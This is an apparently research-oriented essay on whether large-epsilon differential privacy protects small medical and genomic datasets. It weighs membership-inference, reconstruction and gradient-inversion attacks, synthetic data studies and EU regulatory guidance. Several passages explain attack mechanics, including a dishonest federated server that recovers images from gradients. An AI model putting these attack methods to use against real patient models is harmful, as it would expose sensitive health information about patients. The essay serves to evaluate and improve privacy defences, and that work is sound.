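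At an epsilon of 10, the experiment adds little to the proof. With Gaussian noise, the proof already limits an attack to detecting at most 37% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The attack found none of the 13 members tested, which lowers the plausible maximum only to 25%. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because one error among 103 non-members is consistent with a true rate as high as 5.3%.

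The combined attack's result at an epsilon of 200 may partly reflect how Bertoli built it. The published counts imply that all 13 members were among the colluding client's 23 candidate records, and the seven classifiers had trained on all 23 as examples of members. A final classifier that only recognised those 23 records and ranked them at random would find, on average, 2.4 members with one false positive allowed and 4.7 with three allowed. Bertoli reports 4 and 5. The paper describes holding out records to test the final classifier, but doesn't describe doing so for the seven classifiers that feed it. Recognising the 23 records could not by itself explain the result without DP, where the attack found all 13 members with at most three false positives.

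The contest scores rest on more records but aren't conclusive either. If we treat the answers at the two privacy levels as independent, the fall from 39 to 28 correct has a z-score of about 1.8, and chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. But both scores concern the same 73 records, so the proper test depends on how many records the attack got right at one level and wrong at the other, and z could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.3. The fall from 39 without DP to 18 at an epsilon of 10 is much clearer, with a z-score of 3.6 if we again assume independence.

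The score of 28 is probably better than guessing, which would do as well about once in 70 attempts. However, NIST let each team submit three entries before every leaderboard update and counted the best. The best of three random entries would reach 28 about one time in 24. The leaderboard also reported only accuracy, not detection at a low false-positive rate.

Even a real fall between no DP and an epsilon of 200 would not measure the effect of noise alone, because the unprotected models used batch normalisation and the Adamax optimiser, while the private ones used layer normalisation, plain gradient descent and clipping. On CIFAR-10, a change of architecture accounted for about half of the drop in an attack's advantage. Here, only the comparison between epsilons of 200 and 10 isolates the effect of noise, and the fall from 28 to 18 correct guesses again has a z-score of about 1.8.

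### Why NIST reached a different conclusion

NIST's organisers thought less of DP than Bertoli did, concluding that it gave little protection at any epsilon that left the models accurate enough to use. In the June 2026 webinar, they reported that the models with epsilons of 10 and 200 resisted the most successful membership attacks about as well as the models without DP. The best attack on the most vulnerable client had an 80% success rate. While preparing the contest, the organisers had also found that attacks could still succeed with far more noise than it took to make a model useless.

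These findings don't directly contradict Bertoli's, because the 80% is for one client and Bertoli's 53% is for all the contest records. With Gaussian noise and an epsilon of 10, an attack can still be right up to 84% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, so 80% would not break the guarantee.

Noise may have seemed to help so little because of how NIST divided the plants. To imitate institutions that serve different populations, NIST grouped the plants by genetic similarity and gave the clients different mixtures of these groups. An attacker could then guess a plant's client partly from its genetic group, much as an earlier attack distinguished one hospital's patients from those of others. DP doesn't hide such group patterns. At an epsilon of 1, Gaussian noise limits an attack that relies on a single record to about 55% accuracy, so a much more accurate attack would have to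 exploit something else.

The contest also included reconstruction attacks, which try to recover the genes themselves. On the soybean data, they recovered under 10% of the genes that identify individual plants, with or without DP. NIST later gave the dog data problem to Anthropic's Claude and, separately, to the research organisation MITRE. Their attacks took account of how the data encoded each gene and recovered up to 40%, with little difference between an epsilon of 20, an epsilon of 200 and no DP. The low rates in the contest might therefore have reflected weak attacks more than strong protection. Good attacks may not require much expertise, since one contestant built a highly successful one with the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

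NIST attributes the poor trade-off mainly to how the models represented genes. The standard encoding turns each gene into four columns, quadrupling the width of an already wide dataset. NIST suggests first compressing the data using public knowledge about genomes, so that more noise can be added without losing the signal.

### Image classifiers with a few examples per class

The strongest evidence that a weak guarantee can protect a small dataset comes from Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*. They adapted networks pretrained on a large public image collection to small private datasets. They then attacked networks adapted to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using LiRA with 256 shadow models. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 in which they trained only the final layer, with detection measured at a false-positive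 rate of 0.1%.

| Examples per class | Accuracy, no DP | Accuracy, epsilon 8 | Accuracy, epsilon 1 | Detected, no DP | Detected, epsilon 8 | Detected, epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.8% | 38.9% | 4.4% | 82.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 25 | 69.6% | 58.9% | 13.5% | 53.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 72.9% | 67.5% | 32.3% | 41.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 75.8% | 72.1% | 52.1% | 24.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

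Without DP, detection falls as classes grow, in line with the power law. At an epsilon of 8, it is about 1% whatever the class size, so DP helps most where data are scarcest. It also reduces accuracy most there. An epsilon of 8 lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points with ten examples per class, but by less than 4 with 100.

These detection rates are averages, but the weak DP guarantee also substantially protected the most vulnerable image. Tobaben and colleagues set delta to one over the number of training images, or 0.001 with ten examples per class. At that delta, an epsilon of 8 with Gaussian noise provably limits the detection rate to about 16% for any record. Without DP, the rate for the most vulnerable image was presumably at least the 82% average.

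Tobaben and colleagues chose each model's training settings by trying 20 combinations on the private images, and the reported epsilon excludes the privacy loss from this search. The 16% limit is therefore somewhat too low for someone who can see how the settings were chosen.

The private models fit their training data much less closely, which probably explains part of the protection. Without DP, the classifiers usually got all their training images right, even when they did much worse on new ones. With strong privacy, accuracy was similar on training images and new ones. The private and non-private models used the same pretrained network, so a change of architecture can't explain the difference, as it could in the NIST contest.

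To match the accuracy of a non-private model trained on five or ten examples per class, a private model needed about four to eight times as many examples at an epsilon of 8, and 20 to 35 times as many at an epsilon of 1. A clinic with ten cases of each disease might be able to collect 60 of each, but collecting 300 would often be impossible.

DP reduced accuracy much less on some tasks. With 1,000 tissue images in two classes, the best final-layer classifier scored 83.8% without DP, 82.8% at an epsilon of 8 and 79.8% at an epsilon of 1. A clinic with a task like this would have little reason to accept a weak guarantee. In contrast, a network reading house numbers from street photographs, which differ greatly from its pretraining images, needed far more data. With 100 examples per digit, the best version scored 53% at an epsilon of 8 and 91% without DP.

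Stable accuracy can also be misleading. On 1,000 retina scans, classifiers scored between about 73% and 76% at every privacy level. Tobaben and colleagues found that the classifiers were always predicting the most common diagnosis, so they had learned nothing useful that noise could disrupt.

### Synthetic health records

Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (*Aim High, Stay Private*, 2025) released synthetic records from a study of about 600 university students who wore sleep-tracking rings and answered surveys about stress. They generated the records with AIM, a private method that learns noisy relationships between small groups of columns.

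The concern was realistic, since Ghasemizade and colleagues matched four records in the ring data to records in the survey data by week, stress score and sleep time. They then used the eight records in these pairs as targets for a membership attack on synthetic data with an epsilon of 10. The attacker generated many synthetic datasets with and without each target and measured the distance from the target to the nearest synthetic record. A small distance suggested membership. The attack did about as well as guessing or worse on seven targets and slightly better than guessing on the other.

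Ghasemizade and colleagues infer that an epsilon of 10 protects these data and that 5 is a conservative choice. The experiment can't support so strong a conclusion, because they did not run the attack on synthetic data made without DP. AIM doesn't copy whole records, so looking for a close match might have failed even without noise. The targets were also records that matched across two files, so they were not necessarily the most unusual students. If one student in 20 were highly exposed, eight students picked at random would include none of them 66% of the time.

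Students could also answer the survey every week. If the epsilon of 10 applies to a single weekly record, the guarantee is far weaker for a student with many records.

The synthetic data preserved some findings better than others. A model that predicts stress from survey answers explained 71% of the variation with the original data, 69% at an epsilon of 10 and 39% at an epsilon of 1. But a regression on the ring data was less well preserved. It estimated how stress changes when students sleep more than they usually do, and its coefficient was −0.90 with the original data but −0.21 at an epsilon of 10, so a researcher using the synthetic data would greatly underestimate the effect.

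Winzell, Arvidsson and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking privacy and utility in synthetic tabular cohorts for Alzheimer's disease research*, generated synthetic versions of two Alzheimer's datasets, with 1,925 and 3,593 training records. They ran one method, DataSynthesizer, at epsilons from 5 to 200 and also without DP. Its membership-attack score was significantly higher without DP than at any of these epsilons, so even an epsilon of 200 made some difference. But the score without DP was still below 0.5, the level they treat as random guessing.

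The private datasets were also much less useful, and their correlations between biomarkers and memory tests were further from those in the real patients. Two methods without any DP, CTGAN and TabPFN, also had high privacy scores and limited usefulness. Low attack scores may therefore mean only that a method has not reproduced the patients' data well. The scores are also averages, so they show little about the most exposed patient.

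### Clinical cohorts that set epsilon by usefulness

Other teams have found that epsilon rises far above 10 on small clinical datasets. In *HIV-PrivFed*, Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues (2026) trained a federated model to predict which men should have priority for HIV testing. The data covered 4,716 men who have sex with men in 13 European cities. About 10% of them were HIV-positive, an average of fewer than 40 per city. Membership alone would reveal something sensitive about any of these men.

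Rahman and colleagues calculated epsilon separately for each city and found that the smallest city determined the overall guarantee. The least protected city's epsilon ranged from 22 to 224, much higher than the nominal targets. At these values, the attack's AUC was between 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.61 for federated training without DP. It fell to 0.55 at an epsilon of 8 and 0.52 at an epsilon of 4, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They conclude that no setting gave both useful accuracy and a meaningful guarantee. Even an epsilon of 22, with Gaussian noise and a delta of 10⁻⁵, would allow an attack to detect a member in about 74% of runs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

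*Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research*, a cancer study with about 50 patients, used an epsilon of 5 for simple statistics and 60 for more complex ones such as t-tests. An epsilon of 60 gives only a nominal guarantee. The researchers had tried values closer to 1, but the noise made the results unusable.

A stronger guarantee may be workable when little data is released. *Privacy-preserving verification of preprocessing in federated learning for genomic data* reports a membership attack on a dataset of 400 genomes at an epsilon of 3. When the attacker saw 100 gene variants, the attack found under 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, no better than guessing. It found more members when the attacker saw more variants, but still fewer than 40%. Releasing fewer variants may therefore be an alternative to adding more noise.

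### How many records a low error rate takes

Attacks are hard to evaluate on small datasets because there are too few people to measure rare errors. With 103 non-members, the lowest nonzero false-positive rate a single test can show is about 1%. Observing a rate of 0.1% requires at least 1,000 non-members, and showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 with no false positives. Measuring a true-positive rate of 30% to within 5 percentage points requires about 320 members. A hospital with 200 patients can't meet any of these requirements with one model.

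To get more guesses, the hospital could train 64 models, each on a random half of its 200 patients. Guessing whether each patient was in each model's training data would give 12,800 guesses. These guesses are not fully independent, because they concern the same 200 people. Training on only half the data may also make each record easier to detect than it would be in the final model.

A single run also does not reliably identify which patients are exposed. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the records LiRA flags at extremely low false-positive rates vary considerably between runs, while its ranking of records is more stable. They recommend using LiRA to rank records by risk rather than to pick out a small set from one run.

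Finally, attackers in these tests may have had too little reference data. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman prove in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) that an attacker sometimes needs many more reference records than the model was trained on to match one who knows the data distribution fully. Contestants in the NIST challenge had at most 83 known non-members per client, fewer than the number of records the larger clients trained on. An attacker with a large public collection of similar genomes might have detected more members.

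## Arguments for and against settling for a weak guarantee

People with small datasets can seldom measure membership risk precisely, so they have to decide partly by argument whether a weak guarantee is good enough. There is a strong case for training with some noise instead of none when the noise reduces accuracy only slightly. The case for then publishing the model is much weaker if membership alone would reveal something sensitive.

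### Three medical datasets and a dishonest server

In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) call it negligent to train on sensitive data without any DP. They trained models from scratch on three medical datasets. RadImageNet has more than 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images in 165 classes. HAM10000 has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, which the model sorted by whether they needed immediate treatment. MSD Liver has only 131 CT scans, on which the model had to outline the liver and any tumours.

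The table gives average scores over five runs, with delta at 8 × 10⁻⁷. Where a column lists two epsilons, the larger applies to RadImageNet. The first two rows are correlations between predicted and true classes, where 0 is no better than guessing. The last two rows measure overlap with the correct outline. A perfect score is 100 in every row.

| Task | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 or 32 | ε = 10⁹ or 10¹² | No DP |
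|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 65.0 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| Skin lesions | 15.6 | 37.5 | 42.8 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Liver | 42.8 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| Liver tumours | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 29.7 | 28.4 |

With the largest epsilons, the two small datasets showed no statistically significant loss, and RadImageNet kept 99% of its score. But there were only five runs, and they varied enough that DP could be lowering the skin-lesion and tumour scores by about 2.5 points each. Smaller epsilons clearly lowered scores more. At an epsilon of 20, the tumour score fell by four-fifths, so on the small datasets only a nominal guarantee left scores nearly unchanged.

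Ziller and colleagues tested protection by attacking federated training with a dishonest server that chooses the network and its settings. The server adds a layer to the front of the network. For each unit in this layer, the gradient of the weights equals the input image multiplied by the gradient of the unit's bias, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the image. The server also sets the batch size to one so that images don't mix.

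Without DP, this attack recovered essentially every image. With an epsilon of 10⁹, or 10¹² for RadImageNet, it recovered no image well enough to score above 80% on a standard measure of similarity. At an epsilon of 10¹⁵, it recovered 39% of the liver scans with an error of at most 10%.

The comparison probably exaggerates what DP adds in practice, because this server is unusually powerful. With the real RadImageNet batch size of 3,328, the attack recovered under 5% of the images even without DP. Any client who made a simple check would also notice the tampering. A hospital that trains its own model sends no gradients to a server, although an attacker can use a corrupted pretrained model for a similar attack.

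### Why detecting an image is easier than reconstructing it

Membership is a single bit of information, because an image either was in the training data or was not. An earlier version of the paper, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), points out that an image can contain several million bits. Noise that hides an image's contents can therefore fail to hide that the image was in the training data.

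Ziller and colleagues list a noise multiplier of 0.02 for skin lesions at an epsilon of 10⁹. An attacker might see one noisy gradient from such training and want to know whether it came from a certain photograph, whose own gradient has length *C*, the clipping limit. The noise in any direction has a standard deviation of 0.02*C*. An attacker who has the photograph can calculate its gradient and measure how far the noisy one extends in that direction. The expected measurement is *C* if training used the photograph and 0 if it didn't. These values are 50 standard deviations apart, so the attacker will practically always be right.

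An attacker without the photograph has to read each coordinate of the gradient separately. If the gradient spreads evenly over 150,000 numbers, about as many as in a colour image 224 pixels square, each is about 0.0026*C*. The noise is nearly eight times as large, so it hides the picture. Hiding membership from an attacker who has the photograph, at an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 10⁻⁵, would take about 30 times as much noise.

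An attacker who knows what skin lesions usually look like could fill in some of the missing detail, so a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Ziller and colleagues also calculated provable limits on the success of an attacker who only has to match the model to an image in a known collection. At an epsilon of 8, this attacker can succeed for at most 0.04% of RadImageNet images, 1.2% of skin lesions and 18% of liver scans. The liver figure is probably higher partly because there are so few scans to choose from. At an epsilon of 20, the limit for liver scans is 74%. At 10⁹, the limit is 100% for both small datasets, so the protection there is purely empirical.

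Ziller and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using arbitrarily large epsilons, but they consider a very large epsilon better than no DP.

Ziller and colleagues consider membership inference of very low practical relevance, partly because someone who already has a patient's scan has little reason to attack a model trained on it. But the scan may not show everything the attacker wants to know. An employer with someone's old chest scan could learn that the person had cancer by attacking a model trained on a cancer cohort. Ziller and colleagues accept that smaller epsilons remain relevant where membership itself needs protection.

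The best evidence that a nominal guarantee also hinders membership attacks comes from a different experiment, the comparison on CIFAR-10, where DP-SGD with an epsilon in the thousands exposed far fewer canaries than heuristic defences of similar accuracy. The genomics contest gave weaker evidence of the same effect at an epsilon of 200.

### Guarantees that need checking afterwards

To protect data, statisticians traditionally added noise or suppressed values until tests showed an acceptable risk. DP was meant to make such tests unnecessary by guaranteeing privacy in advance. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, argue that tests are still needed when epsilon is large, because any protection then comes from whatever noise happens to be there and has to be measured afterward. In their view, this removes the main reason for choosing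 DP.

They add that epsilon often ends up larger than planned. Repeated releases about the same people have led to totals in the tens or hundreds, even when each release began with an epsilon of 1 or less.

Their objection is right about nominal guarantees, and Ziller and colleagues' reliance on attack experiments supports it. But it is too strong for an epsilon of 8 with Gaussian noise, where the full trade-off curve still rules out most detections at a low false-positive rate. People with little data also have the most to gain from a limit proved in advance, because they have too few records to check the risk well afterwards.

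As an alternative, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez recommend a version of *k*-anonymity, an older approach to publishing tables of records. It requires that nobody with outside data can link a published record to the right person with probability above 1/*k*. This limit is meaningful for any *k* above 1, and it allows a data owner to alter only the records at risk. But it limits re-identification rather than membership inference, and it suits tables better than medical images, which have no separate columns for identifying details. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez concede that it can fail quickly when someone combines overlapping releases, which DP handles better.

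### Labels and false assurance

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez also complain that many organisations describe their data as "DP-protected" at epsilons that guarantee almost nothing, and that these organisations see no need to test the protection. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations assess claims such as a vendor's promise that its software makes re-identification impossible.

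A misleading privacy label can cause harm. Suppose noise halves the chance that any one attacker identifies a patient, but the label leads a hospital to publish a model it would otherwise have shared with a single partner. If ten times as many people then attack the model, the patient is worse off than with no noise and no label.

A hospital that settles for a weak guarantee can still describe its protection accurately by reporting its epsilon and delta, the trade-off curve, whether the guarantee covers an image or a whole patient, and which attacks it tried. Ziller and colleagues do some of this, noting that their RadImageNet guarantee may be weaker for patients who contributed several images. With an epsilon of 10⁹, an accurate description would include the fact that the guarantee rules out no membership attack.

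### Accuracy that patients lose

Noise protects the patients whose records trained a model, but future patients can be harmed if the model makes mistakes. Jebreel and colleagues write that in healthcare even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences, particularly for rare diseases. If a screening model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 89%, it misses one more of every 100 people with the disease. Over a few years of use, the number of people harmed could exceed the number of patients in a small training set.

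One response is to add noise only up to the point where the model's performance measurably drops. This works best with a nominal guarantee, as in the experiments by Ziller and colleagues, but it gives up the proof of protection. It also requires enough test data to detect a drop. With only 50 cancer cases in the test set, a team can't reliably detect a one-point drop in sensitivity, so a team with little data may not know whether the noise has made its model worse.

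The other reply is to reduce the performance lost to noise by starting from a model pretrained on similar images. Ziller and colleagues trained from scratch because they considered ordinary photographs a poor starting point and feared that pretraining on private medical data could leak it. A hospital with a suitable pretrained model may therefore lose less performance than they did at epsilons of 1 to 20.

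### Whether membership inference is overstated

Jebreel and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the critique of large epsilons, argue that membership inference is too weak a threat to justify losing any accuracy. They consider an attack a real threat only if it meets five conditions.

1. Membership could reveal sensitive information.
2. The target model doesn't overfit, meaning that its accuracy on training data is at most 10 percentage points above its accuracy on new data.
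3. The model is competitive, with accuracy within 5% of the best known.
4. At least 95% of the people the attack flags are members, when 10% of the candidates are.
5. The attack is affordable.

One review covered 13 attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Where the original papers gave enough information, only 10 of 37 target models avoided overfitting and only 12 of 50 were competitive. Of the 61 combinations, 16 met the standard for precision, and 8 of the 13 attacks needed a lot of computation. No attack met all four conditions.

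This is a fair criticism of how researchers choose their targets, but it applies poorly to small, sensitive cohorts. Jebreel and colleagues argue that an attacker can infer a hidden attribute with certainty only if the training data cover a whole population, in which case everyone's membership is already known. Yet they acknowledge that membership is revealing when everyone in the data shares a condition such as HIV or cancer. Many small clinical cohorts are like this. A study of 40 of a city's 400 HIV patients doesn't come close to covering the whole population, but anyone who learns that a man took part also learns his diagnosis.

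Small datasets also make overfitting hard to avoid. The second condition would rule out many of the few-shot classifiers trained without DP as unrealistic targets, but a clinic with ten cases of each disease may have nothing better to deploy.

The evidence an attacker needs depends on what the attacker already knows. To become 95% sure that someone is a member, an attacker who starts at 10% needs evidence that is 171 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. An attacker who starts at 50% needs a ratio of only 19. At an epsilon of 8 with Gaussian noise, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can reach a ratio of at most 78. That is too low for a stranger who starts at 10%, but it could be enough for a colleague who already suspects that the patient took part. An insurer might also act on much less than 95% certainty.

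Jebreel and colleagues class an attack as computationally demanding if it trains two or more extra models, regardless of how much computation the training takes. If a clinic has fitted only the last layer of a pretrained network to a few hundred records, an attacker might train hundreds of copies in an afternoon.

Instead of DP, they recommend ordinary measures against overfitting and, where the data are sensitive, training on a sample or replacing unusual values with synthetic ones. Reducing overfitting makes sense for any model. Sampling is less practical when data are scarce, and replacing the most unusual records may expose others instead.

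### How guides and regulators treat a large epsilon

Guides to choosing epsilon disagree most about values between 5 and 20. Ponomareva and colleagues call anything up to 10 reasonable. In a blog post that predates its final guidelines, NIST describes values below 5 as conservative and says experience increasingly suggests that values from 5 to 20 are also robust in a variety of settings. It adds that nobody had yet successfully attacked any deployed system with a large epsilon. But a post on the blog *Ted is writing things* shows that at an epsilon of 7, an attacker's suspicion can rise from 10% to more than 99%. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez note that the inventors of differential privacy regarded values up to 1 as safe.

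The blog and NIST differ partly because the blog's calculation assumes the leakiest algorithm that the definition permits, while NIST relies on experience with real systems. That experience is weak evidence about a model trained on 200 patients, because some of the best-known systems, such as the US census, cover millions of people, and successful attackers may have no reason to disclose their attacks.

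The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers want to know when a trained model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators should judge each case separately.

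*EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data*, a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, explains that the test requires the chances of extracting personal data from the model and of obtaining it through queries to both be insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. *How Anonymous Is Your AI Model* (2024), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists DP as one factor alongside tests against membership inference, reconstruction and other attacks.

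The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply a similar standard to data in general, including AI models. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the public could comment until 30 October 2026. Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it. An attack that works on just one person counts if the attacker can be confident enough of the result to treat that person differently, so a low average detection rate doesn't show that a dataset is anonymous.

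The draft also describes a comparison much like the one in the definition of DP. Under this comparison, anonymised data relate to a person if an attacker could not draw the same conclusion about them from data produced without their records. A weak guarantee allows a large difference between the two versions. If an attack could expose an HIV patient in 7.8% of training runs, as the Gaussian limit allows at an epsilon of 8, the risk would be hard to call insignificant.

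The EDPB also tells organisations not to label data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people can still be identified.

France's data protection authority, CNIL, gives more practical advice. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists warning signs that a model may contain personal data, including rare records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, fine-tuning on personal data, and training without a safeguard such as DP. A small clinic's model could easily show the first three. In one of CNIL's examples, a model predicts lung cancer from patients' locations, medical histories and habits, and some areas have few patients. CNIL considers those rare records reason enough to require attack tests. It recommends "acceptable levels" of DP but gives no number, and it warns that a model that resists one attack may not resist another.

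Such tests may become easier to run. In June 2025, CNIL and three partners announced *PANAME*, a project to build a tool for auditing the privacy of AI models (CNIL, 2025).

### Options for someone with little data

The table compares a hospital's options when it has trained, or could train, a model on a small dataset. The limits are for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Gaussian noise, a delta of 10⁻⁵ and one record per patient.

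| Option | Membership risk for the most exposed patient | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish without DP | No provable limit, and often high when data are scarce | Possible exposure of patients |
| Publish with a nominal guarantee | No useful limit, though known attacks often do worse | Usually little accuracy, but a risk of false assurance |
| Publish with an epsilon of 8 | Detection in at most 7.8% of training runs | Often a large loss of accuracy |
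| Publish with an epsilon of 1 | Detection in at most 0.24% of training runs | Often a useless model |
| Restrict access | Depends on who has access and whether the model leaks | Fewer people benefit |
| Don't release | None from the model | Nobody else benefits |

Publishing without DP is hard to defend for sensitive records if a very small amount of noise would not measurably reduce accuracy. It is easier to defend where membership reveals little, or where even that little noise would cause harmful mistakes.

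A strong guarantee is the best choice when the model stays accurate under it, as the classifier trained on 1,000 tissue images nearly did. When accuracy falls sharply, publishing the model makes little sense. Even a small privacy risk isn't worth taking for a model that helps nobody, and a model that misses tumours could do more harm than having no model.

An epsilon of about 8 suits cases where the model is useful at 8 but not at 1 and membership is only mildly sensitive. Patients in a general imaging study might reasonably accept the remaining risk if someone explained it to them, but being identified would harm people in an HIV cohort more.

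If the model is usable only with a nominal guarantee, the hospital should still add the noise but decide who gets access as though there were no guarantee. Staff who can already open the patients' records would learn little from attacking the model, so using it internally adds little risk. Outside partners could learn more, and their promises not to attack it are only partial protection. CNIL says limited access can reduce the likelihood of re-identification but doesn't automatically make it insignificant, and the EDPB says technical and contractual restrictions aren't enough by themselves to make data anonymous.

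Access controls and noise also fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both. A hospital can monitor queries and withdraw a partner's access. If the model leaks, the hospital can't recall it, but the noise still protects patients. Limiting the model's output, for example to a diagnosis without a confidence score, is a weaker safeguard because some attacks need only the predicted class.

For some cohorts, the best decision is not to release a model. The men in the European HIV-testing study may be one such cohort, since no useful model had a meaningful guarantee. A team could instead keep the model inside the institutions that already hold the records, or wait until it has more data or a better pretrained model.
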